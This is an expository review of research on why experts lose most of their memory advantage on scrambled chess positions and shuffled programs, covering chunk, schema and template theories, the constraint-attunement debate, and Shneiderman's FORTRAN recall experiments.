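# How Experts Lose Their Advantage on Scrambled or Unconventional Material, and Whether AI-Written Work Is Such Material

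## Why experts remember familiar material, and how scrambling tests it

Experts remember material from their field far better than beginners do, often after only a brief look. In the classic example, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds, while weaker players could not. Researchers later found similar advantages in bridge, Go, electronics, basketball and computer programming. Experts lose most of this advantage when an experimenter puts the chess pieces on random squares or the lines of a program in random order. They lose some of it when the material is sound but breaks the field's conventions. Code that language models write and moves that game-playing programs choose may or may not follow those conventions, so these experiments bear on how well human experts can read and judge such work.

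### Chunks, schemas and programming plans

Psychologists explain experts' better memory for familiar material mainly by two kinds of stored knowledge, chunks and schemas. A chunk is a small, familiar group of elements that a person holds in long-term memory and recognises as one unit. A schema is a larger, more abstract knowledge structure with slots, which a person uses to judge what to expect in a familiar kind of situation.

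An ordinary office illustrates both chunks and schemas. Someone who has worked in offices sees a screen, a keyboard and a mouse as one chunk, a computer on a desk, and doesn't need to remember three objects. The same person has a schema for offices, so they know before opening the door that the room will have a desk, a chair and probably some books, and they only have to notice which desk and which chair fill the schema's slots. Marvin Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), an early paper in artificial intelligence, gave schemas a precise form called "frames". The top of a frame holds what is always true of the situation, and below it are slots, each with conditions on what may fill it. Schemas can also make people remember things they didn't see. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) cite a 1981 experiment by Brewer and Treyens in which people recalled seeing books in an office from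 which the experimenters had removed them.

The case for chunks began with the limits of short-term memory, which has room for only a few items. Chase and Simon (1973) reasoned in *Perception in Chess* that if a master can recall 20 or more pieces but has space for about five items, each item must stand for a group of four or five pieces. They proposed that short-term memory holds only a label for each group. Recognising a group and storing its label takes about two seconds, and the player can then retrieve the pieces from long-term memory one at a time, in a fraction of a second each. On this account, a master can hold no more items than a beginner, but recalls more pieces because each item stands for more of them.

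Researchers use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures* (Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly, 2015) points out that "chunk" means a unit of factual memory in one well-known computer model of the mind and a unit of procedural memory in another. Chunks and schemas are also not sharply separate, because in template theory, a later account of chess memory, large chunks develop slots and become schemas.

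Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold, in *Reading a Program Is Like Reading a Story (Well, Almost)* (1983), called the schema in programming a programming plan, meaning a stereotyped piece of program for a common purpose, such as keeping a running total. Détienne, in *Expert Programming Knowledge* (1990), writes out a simpler plan, for a counter, as a list of slots: a purpose (counting how often something happens), a starting value (`Counter := 0`), an update (`Counter := Counter + 1`), a type (whole number) and a context (a loop). In Pascal, the teaching language of the period, `:=` gives a variable a value.

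A programmer who recognises one part of a familiar plan can guess the others. Détienne had experienced programmers read Pascal programs one instruction at a time and say what they expected to follow. They expected a loop as soon as they saw a whole-number variable named `I`, and after `I := 1` they expected `I := I + 1` further down. Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), held that experts also know rules of programming discourse, the conventions for combining plans into programs.

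### The logic of the scrambled control

A much simpler explanation is that experts have better memories. If so, they should do better on any material, organised or not. The scrambled control tests this by destroying only the arrangement, while keeping the elements, their number and the viewing time the same.

This gives four scores, for experts and novices on normal and on scrambled material. Experts may do better overall, as they would if they had good general memories. Everyone may do better on normal material, which would show only that organised things are easier to remember. The interaction between skill and structure is more informative, because it shows whether experts gain more from the organisation than novices do. Chase and Simon found that their master did no better than the weaker players on random boards, and concluded that masters have the same short-term memory limits as everyone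 else. Other evidence is consistent with this conclusion. Gobet and Simon (1996) report in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* that the few studies of chess players' general mental abilities found them no better than people who do not play.

Chunks and schemas predict different results for scrambled material. A randomised board has no opening, plan of attack or overall structure for a schema to fit, so if the experts' advantage came only from schemas, it should vanish. If chunks also contribute, some advantage should remain, because any shuffle produces a few familiar small groups by accident, and a person who knows more of them will spot more of them. Sala and Gobet (2016) tested this in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* by pooling 28 samples with 903 participants from chess, programming,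 music, sport and other fields. The correlation between expertise and recall of random material was .41, or .29 after a correction for weak results that probably went unpublished. In a wider set of 55 experiments, the experts did better in 49.

That is hard to explain with a pure schema theory. It is weaker evidence that chance chunks are the whole explanation, because people with unusually good working memory might also be more likely to become experts. Sala and Gobet reply that the experts in many of the studies were older than the novices, and working memory declines with age. Their argument is reasonable but indirect. Their musical results also show that material can be scrambled to different degrees. Musicians kept an unusually large lead (a correlation of .69), probably because one of the main tasks used five notes with only nine possible positions each, which allows much less disorder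 than two dozen chess pieces on 64 squares.

### Measuring how much of the advantage goes

A correlation on random material shows that some advantage survives. To say how much has gone, one needs the same groups' scores on normal material as well. The expert advantage is the difference between experts' and novices' scores on the same task and material, and the share of the advantage lost is

share lost = 1 − (expert advantage on altered material ÷ expert advantage on normal material).

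A value of 1 means total collapse, and 0 means no loss. Suppose experts and novices study a program and then write down as many lines as they can. The figures below are invented.

| Material | Experts | Novices | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal program | 20 lines | 10 lines | 10 | 2.0 |
| Shuffled, outcome A | 6 lines | 3 lines | 3 | 2.0 |
| Shuffled, outcome B | 4 lines | 3 lines | 1 | 1.3 |

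A large share lost does not by itself refute the general-memory explanation. In outcome A the share lost is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7, but the experts still recall twice as much as the novices, as before. Someone who believed that experts remember twice as much of anything would have predicted this result. The ratio of expert to novice recall also has to fall to refute that explanation, as it does in outcome B, where the share lost is 0.9.

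Gobet and Simon found that an extra 400 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength, went with about five more pieces recalled from game positions but only about one more from random positions. The share of the advantage lost to scrambling was therefore about 0.8. In Chase and Simon's small study, the master placed about four times as many pieces as the beginner on middle-game boards but had no lead on random ones, so the advantage disappeared whether measured as a ratio or a difference.

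The measure has several weaknesses. If the altered task is so hard that everyone scores near zero, the gap between experts and novices shrinks regardless of why the task is hard. If experts barely led on normal material, a small change in either group's score changes the share a lot. The share can also exceed 1 when novices overtake experts. Finally, it depends on whom the researchers recruited. Tucker (2003) notes that "expert" and "novice" are relative terms, and that one researcher's expert may be another's novice. A share of 0.8 therefore means something different in a comparison of masters with beginners than in a comparison of final-year with first-year students.

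### Scrambled, unconventional, and wrong

Shuffling is only one way to take away what experts rely on. A program that Soloway and colleagues wrote for their experiments shows two others. The task is to read numbers until 99999 appears and then report the average of the numbers before it. Most programmers would start the total and the count at zero and test each number before adding it. This version, slightly shortened, does something else:

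```
Sum := -99999;
Count := -1;
REPEAT
   Read(Num);
   Sum := Sum + Num;
   Count := Count + 1
UNTIL Num = 99999;
Average := Sum / Count
```

The loop adds the stop signal to the total and also counts it as an input, but the odd starting values cancel both mistakes. With the inputs 5 and 7 and the stop signal 99999, the total is 12, the count is 2 and the average is 6. The program is correct but unconventional, or "unplanlike" in the terms of this research.

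Putting the program's lines in random order turns it into scrambled material, which no longer computes anything. Changing only the two starting values to the usual zeros makes the opening lines look more normal but makes the program wrong. The same inputs now give a total of 100,011, a count of 3 and an average of 33,337. This version is conventional on the surface but has an error in its content.

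A schema account predicts a different result in each case. Almost nothing in scrambled lines suggests a plan, so experts should not be misled, but they should lose the help that plans usually give them, and their recall should fall most of the way to the novices' level.

The unconventional program misleads experts. The name `Count` and the update inside the loop still remind them of the counter plan, so they expect a starting value of 0. Their performance should therefore drop more than that of novices, who don't have this expectation, and when they make mistakes, they should give the conventional answer instead of the correct one. The drop should be only partial, because much of the program fits familiar plans and experts also have other knowledge. Détienne contrasts the schema account with a "control-flow" view, which holds that programmers first work out the order in which instructions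 run and only later what they are for. She cites a 1987 study by Pennington in which programmers answered questions about that order faster and more accurately than questions about purpose. Experts can still use their knowledge of control flow when a program breaks convention.

Breaking a convention need not always make recall worse. Lew and Howe describe processes that make items that don't belong to a schema more memorable, and less open to false recollection, than items that do. For example, a programmer might remember a starting value of −99999 because it is peculiar.

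When material looks conventional but its content is wrong, experts should still read it quickly and recall much of it, because it fits a plan they already know. They may also "remember" the correct line where the page had an incorrect one, and so miss the error when checking. In a 1984 debugging experiment, Détienne observed that experts had trouble detecting some errors when they strongly expected a particular value and did not verify that it was there. She thinks this is even more likely when people read their own programs. She reports no comparison with novices, so the observation shows that expectations can hurt experts, but not whether beginners would have caught the same errors.

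### Why the task matters

Most of the chess evidence concerns recall, and it is tempting to read a loss of recall as a loss of competence. But the same knowledge can help with one task and get in the way of another. Four tasks come up repeatedly in this literature:

- **Recall:** the participant reproduces the material from memory, usually after a limited viewing time.
- **Filling a gap:** the participant supplies a missing line. Soloway and colleagues removed the starting value of `Count` and did not tell their participants what the program was for. The right answer was 0 in the conventional version and −1 in the other.
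- **Finding an error:** the participant has to notice that the text differs from what it should be.
- **Judging quality:** the participant says how good a program or a move is.

Readers who can rebuild the material from a plan do better on recall tests, though how much better depends on the scoring. Some of Détienne's programmers recalled a counter as `I` when the program had called it `J`, and one recalled a "while" loop where there had been a "repeat". These are errors if recall is scored word for word, but nearly correct if the test is whether the programmer understood what the variable was for. In gap-filling tests, rebuilding from a plan produces the right answer in a conventional program and the wrong one in an unconventional program. In error-finding tests, it can make the reader miss the line that contains the error.

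Chess recall tests and debugging also differ in how much time they allow. A player who sees a chessboard for five seconds can do little more than recognize familiar patterns. A programmer looking for a bug has minutes or hours and can mentally run the code with actual values, which Détienne reports that experts do when debugging and when the text gives them too few cues. An expert might therefore recall an odd program badly but still find its error by running it mentally, or recall a familiar-looking program very well and miss a bug in it.

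Judgements of quality raise a separate problem, because somebody has to decide what the right answer is. Recall can be checked against the original position, and a program can be tested to see whether it computes the average. But an expert who marks down a working program for starting a count at −1 may have a sensible concern that the next person to change it will make a mistake, or may only be surprised by unfamiliar code. A score based only on agreement with other experts cannot distinguish the two, because those experts learned the same conventions.

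## Random chess positions

### Chase and Simon's three players

The belief that chess masters lose their whole advantage on a shuffled board goes back mainly to Chase and Simon, who published the first detailed results for random positions. They tested a master, a Class A player and a beginner. Class A players are good club players, rated roughly 1800 to 2000 Elo. The master was probably Hans Berliner, whom they thank for "his masterful performance as a subject".

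The positions came from advanced players' games published in chess books and magazines. The middle-game positions, from about the 21st move, had 24 to 26 pieces, and the endgame positions, from about the 41st, had 12 to 15. To make a random board, Chase and Simon moved the pieces from one of these positions to random squares. A player looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board next to it, with no time limit.

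The table shows how many pieces each player put on the right square after one look. The figures for random boards are estimates that Gobet and Simon later read off the published graph.

| Player | Middle game | Endgame | Random middle game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Class A player | 8 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |

On middle-game boards the master led the beginner by 12 pieces. On random boards he was one piece behind, so the share of his advantage lost was 1 − (−1 ÷ 12), or about 1.08. The master's score fell from 16 pieces to two, while the beginner's fell only from four to three.

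The evidence is limited, though, because each player saw only two random middle-game boards in this task. The right-hand column therefore summarises six viewings, two of them by a master. A fall from 16 pieces to 2 is too large to be due to the particular boards used. But if masters normally recall one or two more pieces than beginners on random boards, an experiment this small could easily fail to detect the difference.

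Chase and Simon's master scored lower than expected on the game positions, since de Groot's masters had replaced 23 or 24 of 25 pieces. He complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" and that he couldn't get the sense of a board in the middle of an exchange of pieces. Chase and Simon therefore tried nine new positions from a book of puzzles from master games, none in mid-exchange. The master's recall rose from 62% to 81%, the Class A player's from 34% to 49%, and the beginner's from 18% to 33%.

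The master's lead over the beginner was 44 percentage points on the messier positions and 48 on the cleaner ones. All three players did worse by a similar amount on genuine positions that a master finds odd, so the expert advantage stayed almost intact. Shuffling has a very different effect, although three players are too few to be sure, and the puzzle positions may have been easier for other reasons. The puzzles also tested whether the master was simply remembering famous games. He recognised four of the nine positions within a second, but he recalled those four hardly better than the others (83% against 79%).

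### Thirteen experiments pooled

Cognitive psychology textbooks reported the result as a complete loss of the experts' advantage. Gobet and Simon found this implausible, because Chase and Simon had estimated that expertise takes about ten years of intense practice, and a player must meet many strange positions in that time. They therefore collected every experiment they could find in which players saw random boards, with at least 20 pieces on average, for ten seconds or less. They found 13, including Chase and Simon's.

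The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of the 13 experiments, all except Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference and either group were equally likely to recall more, the strongest group would come out ahead in at least 12 of the 13 less than 0.2% of the time. Averaged over all the experiments, the weakest groups placed 2.7 pieces correctly and the strongest groups placed 4.7.

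Researchers had overlooked the gap of two pieces, which was easy to miss. Of the 13 experiments, six had fewer than ten players, and only two showed a statistically significant difference on their own. The gap also varied widely. In one of Gobet and Simon's own experiments, players rated between 1600 and 2000 recalled 3.4 pieces, those between 2000 and 2350 recalled 5.2, and those above 2350 recalled 8.4. In another, players in the same three bands recalled 3.1, 3.4 and 3.6.

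The coin-toss calculation assumes that the experiments are independent. Ten of them came from either Pertti Saariluoma or Gobet and Simon themselves, and experiments that share methods may also share flaws. An obvious one would be guessing, because a player who puts down more pieces will get a few more right by luck. Gobet and Simon could check this only in their own data. In one experiment with random boards, masters put an average of 2.4 pieces on wrong squares, against 5.5 for the class just below them and 3.9 for Class A players. The differences were not significant, and they give no sign that the masters guessed more.

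Strong players therefore do seem to keep an advantage on random boards, though shuffling still removes some four-fifths of it.

### Why a random board still contains chunks

In chunk theory, the remaining fifth comes from small familiar groups of pieces that appear by chance on a shuffled board. Arithmetic shows why these groups help strong players only a little.

A castled white king often stands on g1 with pawns in front of it on f2, g2 and h2. Suppose a board has one white king and six white pawns, and all the pieces land on random squares. The king will stand on g1 with a pawn on g2 about once in 670 boards, with pawns on both g2 and h2 about once in 8,300, and with all three pawns about once in 127,000. Shuffling therefore leaves a few pairs but almost no large chunks.

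Any particular pair is rare on a random board, but a strong player knows a great many pairs. If a player knew 3,000 pairs, each as likely as the king and pawn, an average random board would contain four or five of them. With only 300, most boards would contain none. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody can count the pairs in a player's memory. Each recognised pair takes up one place in short-term memory but yields two pieces, so the player who knows more pairs recalls a piece or two more. On a board from a real game, the same player recognises groups of four or five pieces, and the advantage is much larger.

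Chase and Simon had already seen people using familiar groups on random boards. In a separate task, their players copied a position that stayed in view, and the researchers noted which pieces a player put down after each glance. On the random boards, 18% of the pairs of pieces placed in succession within a glance were neighbours of the same type and colour that did not defend each other, such as two white pawns side by side. Only 0.6% of all pairs on those boards fitted that description. The pattern was much the same for all three players, so it shows that people pick out familiar groups even where these are rare, but not that masters find more of them.

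Gobet and Simon report that in computer simulations, a program's recall of random positions grew with the logarithm of the number of chunks it had learned from real games. Each tenfold increase in the number of chunks added about the same number of pieces to its recall. This would explain why very large differences in chess knowledge produce only small differences in the recall of random boards.

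Stronger players may also have worked out ways of coping with strange positions, although Gobet and Simon knew of no evidence for this. They also know the geometry of the board better. Saariluoma found that masters were better than novices at deciding whether a square such as e4 is light or dark. A master who knows that a1 and c2 are a knight's move apart could use this to remember a white pawn on a1 and a black pawn on c2. The master cannot have learned that arrangement as a chunk of pieces, because the rules don't allow a pawn to stand on a1. Players gain this knowledge of squares from chess too, but researchers cannot distinguish it from knowledge of positions using recall scores alone.

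### Template theory and the CHREST model

For ordinary game positions, the original chunking theory underestimated how quickly players can store information in long-term memory. Researchers showed this by giving players a distracting task between seeing a board and recalling it. The theory also failed to connect chunks of four or five pieces with the broader descriptions players use when they talk about a position.

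Gobet and Simon developed template theory to deal with both. A template begins as a chunk that a player meets repeatedly with small variations. The pieces that stay the same become a fixed core, and the squares or pieces that vary become slots. A template typically holds about ten pieces, and sometimes more than 20 (Gobet and Waters, 2003, *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*). A player who recognises a template on the board retrieves the core at once and only has to fill in the slots.

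A computer program called CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and Retrieval Structures) implements the theory. It stores chunks in a branching network of tests, like the keys botanists use to identify plants. Given a pattern of pieces, CHREST applies a test, follows the branch that matches the result, and repeats this until it has no more tests to apply. It then compares the pattern with the chunk stored there, adding detail if the chunk is incomplete or creating a new branch and chunk if the two conflict.

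Gobet and Waters trained the program on about 50,000 positions from master games. A simulated eye moved around each board and took in the pieces within two squares of its focus. They stopped the training at different stages to get 16 versions, with between 100 and 300,000 chunks each, that represent players of different strength.

In a memory test, each version has five simulated seconds to look at a board and can keep only three chunks in short-term memory. Adding detail to a chunk takes two seconds and filling a template slot takes a quarter of a second, while creating a new chunk takes too long to be useful. The program follows the same procedure on every board, and it does worse on random ones only because fewer of their patterns match anything it has stored.

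A large version of CHREST finds templates in positions from real games and quickly fills their slots, which gives it a very large lead over a small version. In random positions neither version finds templates, so the large one keeps only a small lead from recognising more groups of pieces that occur by chance. The program therefore reproduces both the large drop in experts' advantage on random positions and the small advantage that remains.

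Some other theories of chess memory explain only the loss of the master's advantage. One family attributes the master's recall to high-level knowledge, such as the ability to summarise a board as a particular variation of the Italian opening with pressure on the white squares. Another, associated with Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, holds that experts take in a scene as a whole, without breaking it into parts. Both views, like a pure schema theory, imply that a master has nothing to draw on when recalling a random board. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, compared four theories of chess players' memory and found that random and distorted positions were among the best material for distinguishing them.

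Defenders of these theories could say that masters are simply more familiar with chess pieces and boards in general. Gobet and Simon rightly regard this as an ad hoc addition, but it isn't absurd. The advantage that remains with random positions also counts against these theories only as complete explanations. It is about a fifth of the full advantage, and knowledge of openings and plans might explain a good part of the rest. Template theory itself relies on fairly large structures to explain how much masters recall from real games.

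### The dispute over constraints

In 1998, Kim Vicente and his colleague Wang proposed a more serious rival, the constraint attunement hypothesis, which starts from the environment rather than the mind. They argued that in any field, the purpose of the activity limits how its elements can sensibly be arranged, and that experts can remember material well because they know these limits and pay attention to them. The more constrained the material is, the larger the expert advantage can be, and experts should have no advantage on material without any constraint.

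For chess, Gobet and Waters describe five levels of constraint in Vicente and Wang's scheme. The lowest level is the board, with the number and types of pieces. The next is the paths that the rules allow each piece, followed by tactics, then strategies, and finally the purpose of winning. An expert who sees that White is attacking on one wing can rule out many arrangements at the lower levels, which leaves far fewer possibilities when rebuilding the board. For example, White has probably massed pieces on a particular file, and certain moves are likely.

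Vicente and Wang called this a product theory because it relates the structure of the material to the level of recall without specifying the mental process involved, whereas chunking and template theory describe that process. They also claimed that the existing process theories could not explain expert recall when recall is a "contrived" task, meaning one that is not part of the expertise. Recalling chess positions is such a task, because players don't normally have to reconstruct boards from memory.

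The journal that had published Vicente and Wang's article printed two replies in 2000. Simon and Gobet (2000), in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, denied that current theories had the defects Vicente and Wang said they had. They attributed the disagreement to different views of how psychology should proceed, with Vicente and Wang more interested in performance and Simon and Gobet more interested in process. Ericsson, Patel and Kintsch (2000), in *How Experts' Adaptations to Representative Task Demands Account for the Expertise Effect in Memory Recall*, defended another theory, long-term working memory, in which experts acquire ways of storing and retrieving information that suit the demands of their usual tasks. Vicente (2000), in *Revisiting the Constraint Attunement Hypothesis*, also took both replies to mean that his hypothesis was not new.

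An objection that Vicente and Wang had raised about random boards made the dispute testable. The usual procedure randomises where the pieces stand but keeps the set of pieces from a master game, which leaves some constraint in place. In 10,000 master games that Gobet and Waters sampled after about 20 moves, each side had on average about six pawns, two rooks and slightly less than one queen. A master who knows which pieces are usually left at that stage could use this knowledge even when the squares make no sense. The constraint hypothesis would then predict the small advantage on random boards, so that advantage would not be evidence for chance chunks.

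Vicente and Wang proposed settling the matter with an experiment in which the experimenter also picks the pieces at random. They predicted that the expert advantage would vanish because no constraint would remain. Template theory predicts that a small advantage would persist because some chunks would still occur by chance.

Gobet and Waters carried out this experiment with 36 active players, from weak club players to grandmasters. To make a "truly random" board, they repeatedly picked a random empty square and placed on it a piece chosen with equal probability from the 12 types (six white and six black). One board had three white kings and three black kings, and another had five black rooks and no black pawns. They also used ordinary shuffled boards and two intermediate kinds, in which they replaced one-third or two-thirds of the pieces in this way and left the rest in their game positions.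 Each player saw five boards of each kind, each for five seconds, and rebuilt them on a computer screen.

The grandmasters recalled 83.7% of the pieces on game boards, 18.3% on shuffled boards and 14.8% on truly random boards. The weakest group recalled 40.1%, 12.3% and 12.0%. The ratio of their recall rates fell from 2.1 to 1.5 to 1.2, which is hard to explain if grandmasters simply have better memories for everything. A separate test of visual memory also showed no relation to chess strength.

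On the truly random boards, recall still rose with rating (r = .34), although the masters and experts just below the grandmasters scored slightly higher than the grandmasters. Age may be one reason, since the stronger players in the sample tended to be older and recall of these boards fell by about 2.6 percentage points per decade. With age and visual memory held constant, an extra 100 points on the British rating scale (about the difference between an average club player and a grandmaster) was associated with an extra 5.2 percentage points of recall, or about one and a quarter pieces.

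The next table compares this gain for each kind of board with the gain that CHREST predicted. Gobet and Waters chose four versions of the program that matched the four groups of players on game boards, and used them unchanged on the other boards. The share of expert advantage lost is calculated from the gain per 100 rating points.

| Board | Players' gain per 100 points | Share lost | CHREST's gain per 100 points | Share lost |
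|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game position | 35.0 | – | 33.1 | – |
| One-third of pieces replaced | 11.0 | 0.69 | 21.6 | 0.35 |
| Two-thirds replaced | 6.3 | 0.82 | 7.7 | 0.77 |
| Shuffled | 5.9 | 0.83 | 7.1 | 0.79 |
| Truly random | 5.2 | 0.85 | 6.1 | 0.82 |

Vicente and Wang's prediction for truly random boards failed. The gain did not differ reliably between shuffled boards (5.9) and truly random ones (5.2), so the set of pieces seems to matter little, although Vicente and Wang had thought it might explain the advantage on shuffled boards. Gobet and Waters admit that they may have had too few players to detect a small difference. Sala and Gobet cite a later experiment by Waters and Gobet (2008) in which the skill effect also persisted under different methods of randomisation.

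The hypothesis might be saved by appealing to the physical appearance of the board and pieces. Vicente had mentioned that this is also part of the lowest level of constraint, and a truly random board still looks like a chessboard. Gobet and Waters answer that weaker players use the same kinds of boards and pieces, so this should not favour masters. But masters have spent more time looking at chess pieces, which weakens this answer. Gobet and Waters concede elsewhere that masters may identify individual pieces faster, and this could produce some of the remaining advantage without any chunks.

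They also ruled out several mundane explanations. The stronger players were no more skilled with the mouse, did not report trying harder, and did not put more pieces on wrong squares. Blind guessing would have gained them almost nothing anyway, since a player who placed 32 pieces at random on a truly random board would get about one right.

The other results fit the constraint hypothesis better. Vicente and Wang had expected the expert advantage to shrink as constraint disappeared, and it did, in exactly the order they would have predicted. Chunk theory implies the same order, because boards with more constraint also contain more familiar groups. The experiment is therefore evidence against one prediction about one extreme kind of board, but its results fit the broader claim that experts gain in proportion to the structure left in the material.

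CHREST's predictions were wrong for the boards where one-third of the pieces had been replaced. It predicted that a player at grandmaster level would recall 53% of such a board, but the grandmasters recalled only 28%. It also predicted that replacing a third of the pieces would remove about a third of the advantage, when it removed about two-thirds. This is the most interesting result in the table for understanding how experts cope with mostly normal material, because most of the advantage was lost while two-thirds of the pieces still stood where a master game had put them.

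However, the size of this early loss may depend partly on the procedure. Players saw all 20 randomised boards, mixed together, before they saw any game positions. Some reported that they stopped trying to take in the whole board and concentrated on one row or one quarter of it. That is sensible when a board is too scrambled to recognise, but it would prevent a player from finding a template in a board that was still largely intact. When Gobet and Waters restricted CHREST's simulated eye to two rows, its results came closer to those of the players. A grandmaster who met one slightly corrupted position among many normal ones might do much better than 28%.

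### Random material in other fields

Chess has unusually good data because every serious player has a rating. To find out whether experts in other fields keep some advantage on shuffled material, Sala and Gobet searched for experiments from 1973 to early 2015 in which researchers had shuffled all the elements and tested people at different levels of skill. They tried to exclude studies whose novices knew nothing about the field. They found 45 studies, with 55 experiments and 1,401 participants, and the experts did better in nearly all of the experiments.

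Only 24 of the studies gave enough detail to calculate a correlation between expertise and recall. These supplied the 28 samples behind the average of .41 in the previous section. The latest chess sample is from Gong, Ericsson and Moxley's *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (2015), in which 23 players saw each position for five seconds. Including it is useful because Ericsson favours a rival to the chunking theories, and much of the other chess evidence comes from Gobet and his colleagues.

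| Field | Samples | Correlation with expertise | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 5 | .69 | .35 to .86 |
| Games | 11 | .42 | .25 to .56 |
| Programming | 6 | .36 | .21 to .49 |
| Sport | 3 | .30 | −.04 to .58 |
| Other fields | 3 | .24 | −.09 to .52 |
| All fields | 28 | .41 | .29 to .51 |

The positive correlations for games, music and programming are statistically reliable. Those for sport and for the remaining fields, which include chemistry and taxi drivers' memory for streets, are not, but with only three samples each, this is weak evidence against a correlation. The average correlation is probably too high, since it fell to .29 when Sala and Gobet added estimates for eight experiments that seemed to be missing from the literature.

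The pool also contains at least one questionable case. Sala and Gobet count a 1982 chess experiment by Holding and Reynolds as using shuffled positions, but Gobet and Simon had earlier described the same positions as not really random. Holding and Reynolds had kept pawns off the first and last rows and made sure that every attacked piece was defended. This left some normal chess structure in the positions, which would tend to help stronger players. But the experiment was only one of 28 samples, so it can't have changed the average much.

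Leftover structure of this kind is also the most likely reason for the high figure in music. Four of the five samples came from John Sloboda's experiments with the five-note task described earlier. That task allows only 9⁵, or about 59,000, sequences, whereas 25 chess pieces can stand on a board in more than 10³⁰ ways. Familiar patterns are therefore much more common in random music. If each note is equally likely to fall in any of the nine positions, almost a third of neighbouring notes will repeat or move by a single step, as notes in ordinary tunes often do. A musician can recognise many such fragments, and a few of them cover most of a five-note sequence.

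There are other reasons to distrust the music figure. Sloboda's samples had eight or ten people each, and all five music samples together had 56. One of his novice groups included people with no musical training. In the fifth sample, from a study by Knecht, the novices recalled nothing, which may have exaggerated the gap. Sala and Gobet recalculated the average for all fields without these two samples and got .39, so the overall result doesn't depend on them. The correlation for music was still higher than for the other fields.

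Viewing time made no significant difference, but its effect is hard to separate from differences between the fields. Musicians and chess players nearly always saw the material for a few seconds at most, while programmers had up to ten minutes.

These correlations don't measure how much of their advantage the experts lost, and even comparing them with correlations on normal material could mislead. A correlation reflects how consistently recall rises with skill, relative to the scatter among individuals, so it can stay fairly high even when the rise is very small. Among Gobet and Waters's players, the correlation between rating and recall fell by about half between game boards and shuffled boards, from .68 to .36, while the extra recall that went with a higher rating fell by more than four-fifths. Scores on shuffled boards lie so close together that a lead of a piece or two is enough to produce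 a moderate correlation.

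## Shuffled computer programs

Average scores on working and shuffled code directly show how much of their advantage experienced programmers lose, which the pooled correlation of .36 for programming does not. *Exploratory Experiments in Programmer Behavior* (Shneiderman, 1976) reports these averages for two experiments. Shuffling removed about 77% of the experts' advantage in the first experiment but only about 25% in the second.

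### Shneiderman's first experiment

In the summer of 1974 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at Indiana University, tested 79 people on two short listings in FORTRAN, a language used mainly for scientific calculation. One was a working 20-line program that reads a test value and then 40 numbers, and keeps separate totals and counts for the numbers above the test value and for the rest. The other was 17 lines from a program that works out wages, arranged in random order.

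Everyone studied both listings, and half began with the shuffled one. They had three minutes to memorise each listing and four minutes to write it down. A line counted as correct only if it was identical to the original and roughly in the right place. The table shows the average number of correct lines.

| Group | People | Working program | Shuffled program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience of FORTRAN | 42 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
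| End of a first FORTRAN course | 10 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| Taking more advanced courses | 18 | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| Graduate students and faculty | 9 | 17.3 | 6.4 |

The most experienced group led the people without FORTRAN by 17.3 − 7.1 = 10.2 lines on the working program and by 6.4 − 4.1 = 2.3 lines on the shuffled one. The share of the advantage lost was therefore

1 − (2.3 ÷ 10.2) = 0.77.

The ratio of their scores also fell, from 2.4 to 1.6, so a better general memory can't be the whole explanation. The result doesn't depend on using people who had never seen FORTRAN as the novices. With people at the end of a first course as the novices instead, the experts' lead is 7.1 lines on the normal program and 1.8 on the shuffled one, so the share lost is 0.75. Using percentages, to allow for the different lengths of the two listings, gives 0.73.

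In Shneiderman's data, average recall of the shuffled program rose with each step in experience, and the most experienced group recalled over 50% more lines than the least experienced. He nevertheless wrote that all four groups did equally poorly. He attributed the more experienced groups' higher recall to familiarity with the language. A programmer can remember a FORTRAN statement as one unit, while someone new to the language has to remember the separate symbols. Shuffling the lines leaves these units intact, so experts should keep some advantage.

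The main weakness is that the two listings came from different programs. The working program opens with four very similar lines that set variables to zero, and Shneiderman thought everyone had remembered them as a single chunk. The wage program had no such lines, so shuffling may not explain all of the drop in everyone's scores.

The shuffle also happened to be mild. In the listing people saw, the line that multiplies the hourly rate by the hours still came directly before the test for a 40-hour week. The overtime formula and the line that prints the pay followed a few lines later. An experienced reader could have recognised most of an overtime calculation there, much as a chess master may find a familiar pair of pieces on a random board. A more thorough shuffle might have removed more than 77% of the advantage. A longer program might have had the same effect, because the top group scored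 17.3 lines out of 20 on the working version and had little room to score higher.

### The replication

Critics objected to the use of different programs, so early in 1975 Shneiderman ran a simpler version with a single FORTRAN program of 74 lines. Sixteen nonprogrammers and 16 experienced graduate students took part. Half of each group saw the program in working order and half saw it shuffled. Everyone had 15 minutes to study it and five minutes to write it down.

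| Version | Nonprogrammers | Experienced students | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 13.1 lines | 24.8 lines | 11.7 | 1.89 |
| Shuffled | 10.1 lines | 18.9 lines | 8.8 | 1.87 |

The experts' advantage fell from 11.7 to 8.8, a loss of about 25%. The ratio between the two groups' scores hardly changed, because each group lost a little under a quarter of its score. A better general memory among the experts could therefore explain this result.

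Shneiderman nevertheless took the result as support for chunking. The experienced students' drop of 5.9 lines was statistically significant and the nonprogrammers' drop of 3.0 lines was not. But chunking predicts a larger drop for the students, and this difference in significance doesn't establish one. The averages are also imprecise, because each cell had only eight people. The reported significance level implies a standard error of roughly 2.4 lines for the students' drop. If the nonprogrammers' scores varied as much, the 2.9-line difference between the two drops has a standard error of more than three lines. On that assumption, the data are compatible with the experienced students losing none of their advantage, and they don't quite rule out a loss of 77%.

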